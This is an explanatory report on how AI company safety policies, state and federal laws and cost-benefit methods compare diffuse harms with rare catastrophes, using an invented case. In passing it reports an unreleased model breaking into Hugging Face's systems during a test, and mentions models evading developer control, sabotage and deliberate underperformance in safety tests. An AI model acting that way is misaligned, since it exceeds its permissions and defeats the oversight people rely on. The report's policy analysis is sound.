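# How AI risk frameworks count many small harms against rare catastrophes

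## The problem and an example with numbers

People who build, buy or regulate artificial intelligence (AI) use risk frameworks to judge how much harm a system might do and how to respond. A framework here means any written method for doing this, such as a company policy, a statute, a government questionnaire or an economic calculation. Anyone who applies one soon has to weigh a little harm to each of millions of people against a small chance of killing thousands at once. The two are hard to compare because they differ in how many people suffer, how badly, how often, and in how much anyone knows about them. Current frameworks compare them in different ways, often without stating the method.

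A diffuse harm affects many people or occurs many times, and is small in each case but possibly large in total. Rent-setting software is an example. In *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), the US president's Council of Economic Advisers estimated that it cost US renters an average of $70 a month in the apartments where landlords used it, or about $3.8 billion in 2023. The software, whose main version is called AI Revenue Management, can recommend rents that suit a group of landlords collectively, which are higher than each would choose alone. The Council used a model to compare coordinated rents with the rents it would expect from independent landlords. It thinks the true cost is probably higher, because neighbouring landlords without the software raise their rents too. The $70 was about 4% of the rent, and a tenant who overpays by that much has little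 chance of finding out why.

A concentrated catastrophe is one event, or one linked chain of events, that does very great harm. The real examples so far are warnings. ABC News reported in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI that could have supported biological weapons* (2026) that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research was on how easily the chikungunya virus spreads and how well it evades immunity, which could lead to better vaccines or to a more dangerous virus. Anthropic said its 2025 models were well short of being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user do dangerous biology, but that it can no longer give the same assurance about its current models. The harm from the rent software has a rough dollar figure, but nobody can say how many deaths the blocked request might have led to.

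Because staff and money are limited, trying to reduce both kinds of harm still requires comparing them. A team that spends a month testing whether a model helps with weapons can't spend that month testing its financial advice. Safeguards can also cause harm. Anthropic now restricts a wide range of biology questions that have both peaceful and dangerous uses, and some of the people it turns away will be vaccine researchers. A measure against a catastrophe can therefore impose a small loss on many people, and somebody has to decide how much of that loss to accept.

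*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries, lists ranking such varied risks among the main difficulties for policymakers. Classifying the risks only partly helps. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) separates social and structural risks, whose effects accumulate over time, from catastrophic and existential risks, which could have severe consequences. This is a sensible way to sort harms, but it doesn't show how to weigh harms in one category against harms in the other.

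### The basic terms

Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025) gives much the same definition, taken from system safety, the branch of engineering that developed around nuclear plants and aircraft. Severity is how bad the harm is if it happens, but it can refer to the harm to one person or to the total, and the difference matters a good deal for diffuse harms. A $70 overcharge is mild for most tenants, but the total loss of $3.8 billion from the same overcharging is not.

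Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size:

expected harm = probability × size

A 1 in 100 chance of losing $1,000 is an expected loss of $10. If several outcomes are possible, one multiplies each by its own probability and adds the results. The number is an average, and it can describe very different situations. Suppose that each year a million people each run a separate 1 in 100 chance of losing $1,000. The expected total is $10 million, and the actual total will nearly always land within a few per cent of that. Now suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance each year that all million people lose $1,000 together. The expected total is again $10 million, but in 99 years out of 100 nobody loses anything, and in the remaining year the bill is $1 billion. Whether the two situations are equally bad is a real question, and expected harm alone settles it by treating them as equal.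 (AI systems can blur the contrast. Millions of people may rely on one model, so a single fault can reach many of them at the same time.)

Aggregation means combining harms to different people, or harms of different kinds, into one judgement or number. Combining amounts of rent is mostly arithmetic, but combining rent with deaths requires a conversion rate, and not everyone accepts that one exists.

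A threshold is a line that changes what the people applying a framework must do. A severity threshold is an amount of harm below which a framework does not count a risk at all. A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers added safeguards because it could lead to severe harm. Thresholds save effort, since nobody can analyse everything, but a harm just under a severity threshold counts for nothing rather than a little.

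Cost-benefit analysis expresses the good and bad effects of a decision in money, as far as possible, and compares the totals. It accounts for lives by putting a price on small reductions in the risk of death. Its users therefore have to state explicitly how much money they would weigh against how many deaths, which is the main reason some people like it and others object to it.

### Three kinds of framework

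A frontier safety policy is a developer's published rules for managing the most severe risks of its most capable models. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), it counted twelve companies with such a policy in December 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Company staff test a model for dangerous abilities and compare the results with the policy's thresholds. This helps the company decide how to protect the model, whether to release it and sometimes whether to continue developing it. Nine of the twelve policies set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. OpenAI describes its policy, the Preparedness Framework, as a guide for identifying progress in capability and planning the company's response.

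A model can reach a threshold and still be released. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra became the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions, tightened security around its own internal use of the model, and released it.

Legislators have since built on these policies. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers of frontier models to write, publish and follow a framework of this kind, including the thresholds they use to identify a catastrophic risk. In the European Union, companies that sign a voluntary Code of Practice, which helps them comply with the AI Act, agree to define tiers of risk based mainly on what a model can do. So the companies' way of dividing up harms now has some legal force. However, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*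 (2026) argues that emerging safety practices for frontier AI often fit badly with established risk management and may even undermine it. Bengio and colleagues also note that AI companies rarely set explicit numerical limits on risk, as the aviation and nuclear industries do.

An impact assessment is a structured review, typically used by public bodies, of what a particular system may do to the people it affects. Canadian federal departments, for example, must complete the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* for certain automated systems. The government's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* describes these as systems that make or support an administrative decision about a client. The tool is a questionnaire on matters such as rights, health, economic interests and how easily someone can reverse the decision. Officials fill it in at the start of the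 design phase and again before the system goes live. The answers determine one of four impact levels, from little or no impact to very high impact. Each level sets the safeguards the department must adopt, including the kind of peer review and the extent of human involvement. Because assessments like this one start from a specific use and the people it affects, they identify ordinary harms to ordinary users more readily than a frontier safety policy does.

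Governments use cost-benefit analysis mainly to decide whether to adopt a regulation. US federal agencies have had to assess the costs and benefits of their major regulations since 1993, as Robinson explains in *Guidance Is Not Enough*, and the White House budget office oversees the process. *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* (Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi, 2026) traces the underlying rule to President Reagan's 1981 order that agencies regulate only if the economic benefits outweighed the costs.

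That link between the analysis and the decision has recently weakened. Fraas and colleagues report that since January 2025 the Trump administration has directed agencies to repeal or trim existing regulations according to whether a statute requires them, without regard to costs and benefits. But the administration has also extended the analysis requirement to independent agencies, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis Under the Trump Administration*.

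All three kinds of framework could apply to the same AI model. Its developer would test it under a frontier safety policy, a government department wanting to use it for benefit claims might have to complete an impact assessment, and an agency drafting a major regulation on such models would weigh costs and benefits. Each would ask a different question, and their answers might not be compatible.

### An invented case

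The following case is invented, including every number in it. An AI assistant has 500 million users, and it causes or risks two harms.

| | Harm A | Harm B |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | People suffer a loss worth $150 each | One event kills 100,000 people |
| How often | Every year | A 1 in 10,000 chance each year |
| How many people | 2% of users, or 10 million | 100,000 |

Which harm is worse depends on the method used to compare them. Someone who judges by what happens in a typical year will count only Harm A, because Harm B does not occur in a typical year. Someone who judges by the worst possible outcome will pick Harm B. A company applying a frontier safety policy may never consider Harm A. Fearnley and colleagues would probably also leave Harm A out of safety assessment if the loss is purely financial. They want engineers to add psychological harm to the physical harm already covered,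 but they class economic harm as a matter for the wider ethics of AI. An economist could count Harm A directly, since it is already in dollars, but would need to put a dollar value on lives before assessing Harm B.

The size of the user base is realistic. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week. The rate and cost of Harm A are harder to support with evidence. The Decoder describes one relevant measurement in *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. The start-up Oumi, working for The New York Times, analysed 4,326 Google searches and found that the AI-written answers were right 91% of the time with the newer of two Gemini models. At Google's scale, the remaining 9% means millions of wrong answers an hour. Google says the study has "serious holes". Even if the figure is right, it counts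 only errors, and most wrong answers presumably do the reader no harm. Estimating losses would require knowing who acted on the errors and what happened next.

The case deliberately doesn't specify whether the same 10 million people lose $150 every year or a different 10 million, or whether $150 is a nuisance to them or a week's food. It also doesn't specify whether the people who die in Harm B ever used the assistant, or how anyone arrived at the figure of 1 in 10,000. Some methods require these details and others don't use them, which is part of why they give different results.

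### The steps of a comparison

A full comparison of Harm A with Harm B has eight steps, and few frameworks include all of them. A framework that leaves out a step usually still makes a choice by default. For example, a framework with no rule for weighting disasters in effect gives them no extra weight.

1. Scope: decide which harms to consider at all.
2. Scoring: give each harm a rating, such as "moderate" or "very high".
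3. Estimating: work out how likely each harm is and how bad it would be.
4. Adding up: combine harms to different people, or explain why they should stay separate.
5. Weighting: decide whether many deaths in one event count for more than the same number of separate deaths.
6. Discounting: decide how much a later harm counts against a present one, and allow for harms that build on one another.
7. Checking for omissions: look for kinds of harm that the earlier steps left out.
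8. Deciding: choose what to do, and record the reasons.

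## Which harms company safety policies let in

A company may care about harms outside its frontier safety policy, but those harms don't go through the testing and approval that the policy requires. The choice of which harms to include can therefore settle the comparison between many small harms and rare catastrophes before anyone has estimated either. OpenAI sets the scope with casualty and dollar figures and a list of criteria. Anthropic relies on the ordinary meaning of the word "catastrophic", and Google DeepMind has recently added a second, lower level of harm.

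### How OpenAI defines severe harm

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers risks of "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or economic losses of hundreds of billions of dollars. In the invented case, Harm A costs 10 million people $150 each, or $1.5 billion a year. If "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, Harm A is less than 1% of the economic threshold. The $3.8 billion that rent-setting software cost US tenants in 2023 is about 2% of it. Harm B, with 100,000 deaths, is well above the threshold for deaths.

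The definition has no minimum probability. Harm B has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, so its expected toll is 10 deaths a year, but OpenAI defines severity by how bad the harm would be if it happened. Staff consider probability later, when they judge how likely the harm is with safeguards in place. A loss of $1.5 billion that happens every year is excluded before that step.

OpenAI's wording also doesn't require the deaths or losses to come from one event or fall within a set period, so a harm that is small for each person could qualify if it reached enough people. A loss of $400 to each of the assistant's 500 million users would total $200 billion. A fault that gravely injured one user in 100,000 would also qualify, because it would injure 5,000 people. On size alone, OpenAI excludes diffuse harms with moderate totals but not the largest ones.

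Safety policies also exclude harms through their choice of units. OpenAI counts only deaths, grave injuries and economic damage. An unfair decision about someone's benefits, or a false belief about an election, counts only if it leads to one of these. The Canadian government's questionnaire, by contrast, covers rights as well as health and economic interests.

### The five criteria

Severity is one of five criteria that a risk must meet before OpenAI makes the capability behind it a Tracked Category. OpenAI measures Tracked Categories most closely and prepares safeguards for when a model crosses a capability threshold. The three current categories are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). OpenAI took the criteria partly from Meta's Frontier AI Framework. The table applies the criteria to the invented case.

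| Criterion | What it requires | Harm A | Harm B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable causal path from frontier AI to severe harm | Fails: the path is easy to describe, but the harm at the end is too small | Depends on the path, which the case leaves open |
| Measurable | Tests of ability that closely track the potential for severe harm | Probably fails | Likely to pass for a biological attack or a cyberattack |
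| Severe | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars lost | Fails | Passes |
| Net new | An outcome nobody could bring about with existing tools and without frontier AI | Probably fails | Depends on the path |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that nobody can feasibly put right | Probably fails | Passes |

Even if Harm A were large enough to count as severe, it would still have trouble with the other criteria, starting with measurability. Cybersecurity suits this criterion well because an attack either works or it doesn't, and a model that can write one is more dangerous if misused. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's Astra model got full marks on ExploitBench, a test of writing working attacks on known software flaws. Staff worried that the model might have seen the test material before, so they built a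 new version from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on these than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Harm A is different because it depends on what millions of people ask, how far they trust the answers and how much money they have to lose. A test of the model's ability can't measure most of these things. A more capable model might even cause less of the harm because it would make fewer mistakes, and a capability threshold would then single out the less harmful models.

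The same criterion can also exclude catastrophes. In 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks into its Research Categories, which are for abilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't meet all five criteria. OpenAI said this was because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

An outcome is "net new" if nobody could bring it about with existing tools and without frontier AI. OpenAI gives the tools available in 2021 as an example of the baseline. The early fixed date matters because almost no harm would seem new compared with what last year's models made possible. Even against the 2021 baseline, Harm A does not seem new, because people lost money to bad advice and unfair prices long before chatbots.

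There is some room for argument, because OpenAI compares outcomes "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". A single assistant misleading 10 million people in the same way is arguably new in scale. But "threat actor" suggests an attacker, and Harm A has none. The two main sources of danger OpenAI considers when planning safeguards are malicious users and misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions. An assistant that is simply wrong about bank charges doesn't fit either description well.

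OpenAI singles out new risks because, it says, past deployments provide information about existing risks, whereas a new kind of harm may need strong safeguards before it has ever happened. This is sensible, but it doesn't help much with an old harm that AI makes far more common, such as fraud, which hurts its victims just as much whether or not similar frauds existed in 2021.

The last criterion is the hardest for diffuse harms to meet. The severe harm must be felt as soon as it occurs, or be inevitable because there is no feasible remedy. A financial loss that builds up over months meets neither condition, because the company can correct the model and the money can be refunded. Such harms leave time to learn from mistakes, which a pandemic may not allow.

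That reasoning assumes someone notices the harm. Most tenants whose landlords used rent-setting software wouldn't, so the possibility of a refund isn't worth much to them. The criterion could still cover some slow harms. If AI gradually destroyed people's trust in public institutions and nobody knew how to restore it, the loss could count as irremediable, but it would be hard to find a test that could predict it.

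OpenAI doesn't seem to apply these criteria very strictly. Its "High" threshold for cybersecurity partly reflects a worry that a model could automate existing kinds of cyberattack and increase their volume. Many ordinary attacks on many victims would be close to a diffuse harm, and would be new mainly in quantity. OpenAI also tracks AI self-improvement, though it describes the possible consequences as hard to predict. The company calls its assessment "holistic", and says that it "may decide" to track an ability that presents a real risk of severe harm. So the criteria guide a judgement, and the company is probably more likely to include a harm if it comes from an ability it already regards as dangerous.

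### The rewrite that OpenAI announced in 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI said it would change the framework. It was responding to a test in which an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and to early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the higher of the framework's two levels. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the change as a rewrite of the company's main security document. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes it more mildly, as a plan to "evolve" the framework so that it brings the company's safeguards together across training and deployment and reflects what future models can do. Outside organisations will help revise it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules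 after the Hugging Face breach*.

The changes OpenAI announced in August concern monitoring, alignment and the security of the environments where it trains and tests its models. The company announced nothing about the definition of severe harm or the five criteria. If the rewrite follows that outline, it will change how OpenAI handles the risks it already tracks, but not how it treats diffuse harms.

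No new version seems to have appeared by early December 2026. When OpenAI confirmed on September 1 that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, it used the existing thresholds and concluded that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. At the end of that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* gave early guidelines for documenting the safety of training runs and noted that a framework to codify them was still in progress. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes the company's protections at each stage, from isolated test environments during research to defences against misuse after release.

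OpenAI wrote in version 2 of its framework that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level, but Astra appears to have reached one before an update.

The Hugging Face break-in also shows how a smaller harm can influence a policy designed for catastrophes. The damage was presumably far below OpenAI's severity threshold. OpenAI took the break-in seriously because a model that breaks into one firm's systems might do something much worse later. Harm A is unlikely to get attention this way, since small financial losses aren't usually a sign that a disaster is coming.

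### Anthropic's plain meaning and Google DeepMind's lower level

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, uses "catastrophic risk" for the worst harms that advanced AI might do. Its examples are the "fundamental destabilization of global systems" and existential threats, which could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. It has no equivalent of OpenAI's figures. Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and deals with legal definitions in separate documents.

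Harm A is clearly not a catastrophe in this sense. Harm B almost certainly is one in everyday speech, but 100,000 deaths would not threaten humanity's existence and might not destabilise global systems. The closest the policy comes to a number is a footnote about new chemical and biological weapons, where Anthropic has in mind events at least as bad as COVID-19, which killed millions of people.

The policy is more specific about abilities. Anthropic lists four capability or usage thresholds that call for stronger protections:

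- AI that significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons of known kinds
- AI that can replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this sort
- AI with enough access and independence to carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely
- AI that can automate or greatly speed up research in fields such as weapons, energy and AI itself

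None of these is specifically about cyberattacks, which are one of OpenAI's three Tracked Categories. But the list is a minimum. Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months that explains the criteria for choosing which catastrophic risks to assess. The company can therefore add a risk without rewriting the policy, but an outsider has to read the latest report to find out what is in scope.

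Leaving out the number has advantages. Nobody can dismiss a risk because the estimate is 900 deaths instead of 1,000, and "destabilization of global systems" could include a slow political or economic breakdown that is hard to express in deaths or dollars. But an outsider can check Harm A against OpenAI's figures with arithmetic, while applying Anthropic's definition means guessing how the company would use the word. That guess is easy for Harm A and much harder for a loss of, say, $100 billion spread over many countries.

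In version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from April 2026, Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels for abilities that could lead to "significant" harm, a step below the "severe" harm that the framework already covered. These levels still classify capabilities, so an assistant that costs people money through ordinary mistakes would be hard to place on them, however large the total loss.

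### Persuasion and manipulation

The companies have disagreed most visibly about manipulation. The concern is that people could use AI to run influence operations, which are coordinated and often covert attempts to change what many people believe or how they vote. Manipulation is a useful test of how policies treat diffuse harm because an operation could decide a close election even though its effect on each person may be slight.

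OpenAI's original framework, from December 2023, had a category for persuasion. The company removed it in April 2025. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI itself put it more narrowly, writing that persuasion risks did not fit the criteria for inclusion and that many of them needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It would handle them through other means:

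- its Model Spec, a published description of how its models should behave
- a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying
- investigations of misuse, including influence operations

OpenAI also mentioned that it supports state legislation on labelling the origin of AI content and has a role in C2PA, a group that works on technical standards for such labelling.

OpenAI didn't say which of the criteria persuasion fails. It could fail several, because a swung election is hard to express in deaths or dollars, propaganda is much older than 2021, and opinions tend to change gradually. Yet OpenAI tracks cyberattacks, and a model that automates existing propaganda and increases its volume is similar to one that does the same for existing cyberattacks. The best reason for treating them differently is probably that the financial damage from a cyberattack is easier to estimate, and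 it's easier to test whether a model can carry one out.

That still doesn't explain why OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework altogether instead of making it a Research Category. OpenAI created those categories in the same revision for abilities that don't meet the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. They include nuclear weapons and a model's ability to underperform deliberately in safety tests.

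Later in 2025, Google DeepMind did the opposite and added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. It kept its severity test and focused on models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. Since the two companies were looking at much the same technology, they presumably disagreed less about what models can do than about which harms a safety policy should cover and how direct the path to those harms has to be.

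Manipulation returned to OpenAI's published policies in May 2026 in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is meant to show how the company meets its legal obligations, including California's law and the European Code of Practice. It lists four kinds of "systemic" risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation includes influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion or undermine democratic processes. Legal requirements probably explain the change better than any new view of the danger. When it announced the document, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for how it manages the most serious risks.

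OpenAI now uses two severity thresholds, because its newer document includes the much lower legal figures of 50 deaths or $1 billion from a single incident. OpenAI still treats manipulation differently from the other three risks. For each of those, it describes three tiers of increasing capability, with examples, and estimates the probability and severity of harm. For manipulation it gives no tiers or examples, and it calls its approach "exploratory" because the area is so new. That reason is slightly odd, since OpenAI already had a persuasion category in 2023.

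Before deploying a model, OpenAI decides whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards, partly by reviewing the tiers for each kind of risk. Manipulation has no tiers, so it's hard to see what finding would lead staff to hold a model back.

OpenAI argues that monitoring after release is often a better response to manipulation than testing beforehand. This has some merit, because the damage a persuasive paragraph does depends on who posts it, how often and to whom. Influence campaigns also take time, so investigators may be able to stop one before it has much effect. But monitoring can't support a decision not to release a model. It also works best against organised campaigns, where investigators can look for suspicious accounts. They would have no campaign to find if an assistant slightly shifted the political views of millions of ordinary users without anyone intending it.

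### The case for a high bar

OpenAI says it set a high severity threshold so that the most severe risks "receive attention commensurate with their magnitude", and that its wider safety work covers many lesser harms. Anthropic similarly writes that catastrophic risks are not the only ones it considers important, and that its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts address other concerns. It wants to keep the Responsible Scaling Policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, rather than expand it to cover all the company's obligations.

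There is a good practical argument for limiting a safety policy to a few severe risks. Everyday harms produce complaints, press coverage and lawsuits, while a disaster that has never happened produces none, so a team responsible for both could easily spend all its time on the everyday harms. A short list of risks also allows more precise rules. OpenAI can describe in a few lines what a model must be able to do before it counts as Critical for cybersecurity, but it would struggle to do that for every way a chatbot might harm someone.

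The argument from magnitude is weaker. If attention matched magnitude, a harm costing $1.5 billion a year would get a little, and one costing $150 billion would get a hundred times as much. Both fall short of the "hundreds of billions" in OpenAI's definition, at least on one year's losses, so the framework requires nothing for either. Magnitude should also depend on probability. Harm B has an expected toll of 10 deaths a year, and whether that is worse than losing $1.5 billion depends on how one values a life. Neither company makes that comparison when it decides what its policy covers.

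Sending lesser harms to other policies also changes what the company has to do about them. OpenAI can't release a model that reaches its High threshold to the public until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them. A usage policy mainly sets rules for customers. Someone who loses $150 by following bad advice hasn't broken any of those rules, so a usage policy might not cover Harm A.

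Under OpenAI's framework, staff weigh small harms to many people against a possible catastrophe only when those harms come from the safeguards rather than the model. The Safety Advisory Group is supposed to recommend safeguards that are as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. When preparing to release Astra, OpenAI warned that extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring of training and testing uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, but gives no comparable figure for users' lost time.

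In 2024, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh raised a different objection, arguing that company safety policies overlook harms with indirect causes and the combined effects of many models. Suppose, for example, that a hundred AI products each cost their users $2 billion a year. Together they would do $200 billion of damage, enough to count as severe under OpenAI's definition. But if each developer looked only at its own product, each could correctly conclude that the harm was 100 times too small to consider.

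Anthropic has since accepted part of this. It says in its current policy that catastrophic risk depends on many developers, and that what matters for society is their combined risk. It uses this point to explain why it no longer promises to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what its competitors do. However, Anthropic is thinking of several companies that each add to the chance of a catastrophe. The hundred products in the example never cause a catastrophe, but their losses add up.

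The companies handle indirect causes better. Anthropic's threshold for sabotage covers actions that do no catastrophic harm themselves but make a later catastrophe more likely. OpenAI tracks self-improvement because faster AI research could bring new dangers more quickly than people can respond to them. Both companies took these indirect routes to disaster seriously before any disaster had happened, but neither has a comparable category for indirect routes to many small losses.

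## How laws define a harm large enough to count

The law may still cover a harm that a company leaves out of its safety policy. That depends on three things legislators decide: how much harm counts, what has to cause it, and whether it is counted over one incident, a course of conduct that lasts for months, or a whole population. For diffuse harm, this unit of counting often matters more than the amount, though the amount gets most of the public attention. US laws on frontier models count the harm from a single incident. EU law and US consumer protection law can cover small harms to many people, with some gaps.

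### The catastrophe laws in California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its aim, according to Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, is to generate evidence about AI risks that can inform later policy. The framework it requires of large developers covers "catastrophic risk". The full text, available in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines this as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to either of two outcomes:

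- the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property

The harm must also arise "from a single incident involving a frontier model" that does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts with no meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
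- evades the control of its developer or user

Theft includes "theft by false pretense", which means getting property by lying. Property can be tangible or intangible, so it presumably includes money, but a fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition almost word for word. The governor signed the original act in December 2025 and an amended one in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

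SB 53's thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, are far lower than those in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. If the two thresholds represent equally serious harm, each death or injury is equivalent to $20 million in damage. An earlier draft of the bill set the number of people at 100 and the damage at the same amount, which would make each death or injury equivalent to $10 million. Probably nobody chose the figures with this in mind. The law also doesn't add the two kinds of harm together, so an incident that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would meet neither threshold.

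Harm B in the invented case, with 100,000 deaths, is 2,000 times the casualty threshold. If it came from a biological weapon that the assistant gave expert help with, the main remaining question would be whether a 1 in 10,000 chance each year is "material". Neither law defines how likely a material risk must be, so developers must decide.

### Applying the single-incident rule

A single-incident rule counts only harm from one event, so it never adds separate small losses together. Harm A consists of 10 million separate losses of $150 each. They total $1.5 billion, which is more than the $1 billion threshold in the two laws, but none of them meets it because no single incident causes more than $150 of harm. A single failure that caused $1.5 billion of property damage would exceed the threshold by half.

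An incident that exceeds the figure must also have one of the listed causes to count. The table shows how both requirements would apply to four ways of losing $1.5 billion.

| What the assistant might do | More than $1 billion from one incident? | Listed cause? | Catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give wrong advice that costs 10 million people $150 each over a year (Harm A) | No | No | No |
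| Destroy $1.5 billion worth of business records in one night through an ordinary fault | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
| Break into a bank without human oversight and take $150 from each of 10 million accounts in one night | Yes | Yes, a cyberattack and theft | Yes, if the risk is foreseeable and material |
| Trick 10 million people out of $150 each, without human oversight, in separate conversations over a year | Doubtful | Yes, theft by false pretense | Doubtful |

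The bank customers in the third row lose the same amount as the people in the first. The fraud in the fourth row is the hard case, because the law doesn't define "incident". A lawyer could argue that releasing the model was the incident and that all 10 million losses arose from it.

The history of SB 53 makes that argument harder. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes an earlier draft that covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". A year-long fraud would easily count as a scheme or a course of conduct. Legislators later removed both terms, and a court might well conclude that they meant to exclude such cases. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes a similar change in New York, where the amended RAISE Act specifies harm from a single incident.

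Even a dramatic event can be hard to count. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the leaseholder of the World Trade Center and its insurers went to court over whether the two plane strikes were one "occurrence" or two. Billions of dollars depended on the answer. Two juries reached different conclusions for different groups of insurers, partly because the policy wording differed.

### Why have such a rule, and what does it cost?

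Legislators gave no reason in SB 53's formal findings for the single-incident wording, but one of its practical advantages is a clear trigger for reporting. California requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, and New York requires a report within 72 hours. Staff can usually tell when a cyberattack happened, but nobody could tell on which day the total losses from bad advice passed $1 billion.

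Causation is also easier to prove for one event. Investigators can examine the logs of an attack and work out what the AI model did. To establish Harm A, they would have to estimate what 10 million people would have done without the assistant. The Council of Economic Advisers needed an economic model to make a similar estimate for rent-setting software. An estimate of this kind is good enough for a policy debate, but it's an awkward basis for a legal duty with a deadline.

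Adding up small harms would also burden companies and officials. An assistant with 500 million users would pass $1 billion in harm if it cost each of them a little over $2 a year. Most very popular products probably do that much harm, along with a lot of good. If companies reported all of it to the office that handles warnings about weapons and escaped models, staff might miss the urgent reports.

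The list of causes already excludes most ordinary losses, which weakens this last argument. Harm A would not count in California even without the single-incident rule, because honest mistakes about bank charges aren't theft. The rule matters mainly when a model does one of the listed things many times on a small scale. If a model acting alone carried out 30 unrelated cyberattacks in a year, each causing $50 million of damage, the total would again be $1.5 billion, but none of the attacks would count by itself.

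The loss of coverage may not be serious for cyberattacks, because a model that can carry out 30 of them probably also poses a material risk of a much larger one. Fraud is different because a model could be very good at cheating people out of $150 but have no prospect of taking $1 billion at once. A legislature could address this by keeping the single-incident rule for urgent reports and also requiring a yearly estimate of total losses from the same causes. This would add to developers' costs but give officials a reason to look for the total.

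Both states count some much smaller harms if the cause is alarming enough. Their definition of a critical safety incident includes loss of control over a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, with no minimum number of victims. A developer would have to report losing control of a model that then injured one person, but not wrong advice that cost users $1.5 billion.

### Two federal proposals

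The FRONTIER Act is the main AI safety bill before Congress. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two House committees. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses California's figures and single-incident rule and adds help with cyber weapons to the listed causes.

The bill also contains an explicit comparison of good and bad effects, which the state laws lack. Licensed evaluators would check whether the largest developers reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The risk is acceptable if a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh it, taking into account the probability and magnitude of both.

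This is a kind of cost-benefit test, but it seems to leave out diffuse harm, even though it can count small gains to many people in a model's favour. Suppose the invented assistant is worth $10 a year to each of its 500 million users, or $5 billion in total, before subtracting Harm A. An evaluator would weigh that $5 billion against Harm B. The definition doesn't require them to subtract the $1.5 billion that users lose through Harm A, although a careful evaluator might do so when estimating the benefits.

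Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill in Congress, which Politico published on October 16, 2026. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court.

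Some critics objected to the figures. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) remarked that causing $999 million of damage and killing 49 people apparently "isn't really a problem". Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reported complaints that the proposal lets technology firms "dictate acceptable body counts".

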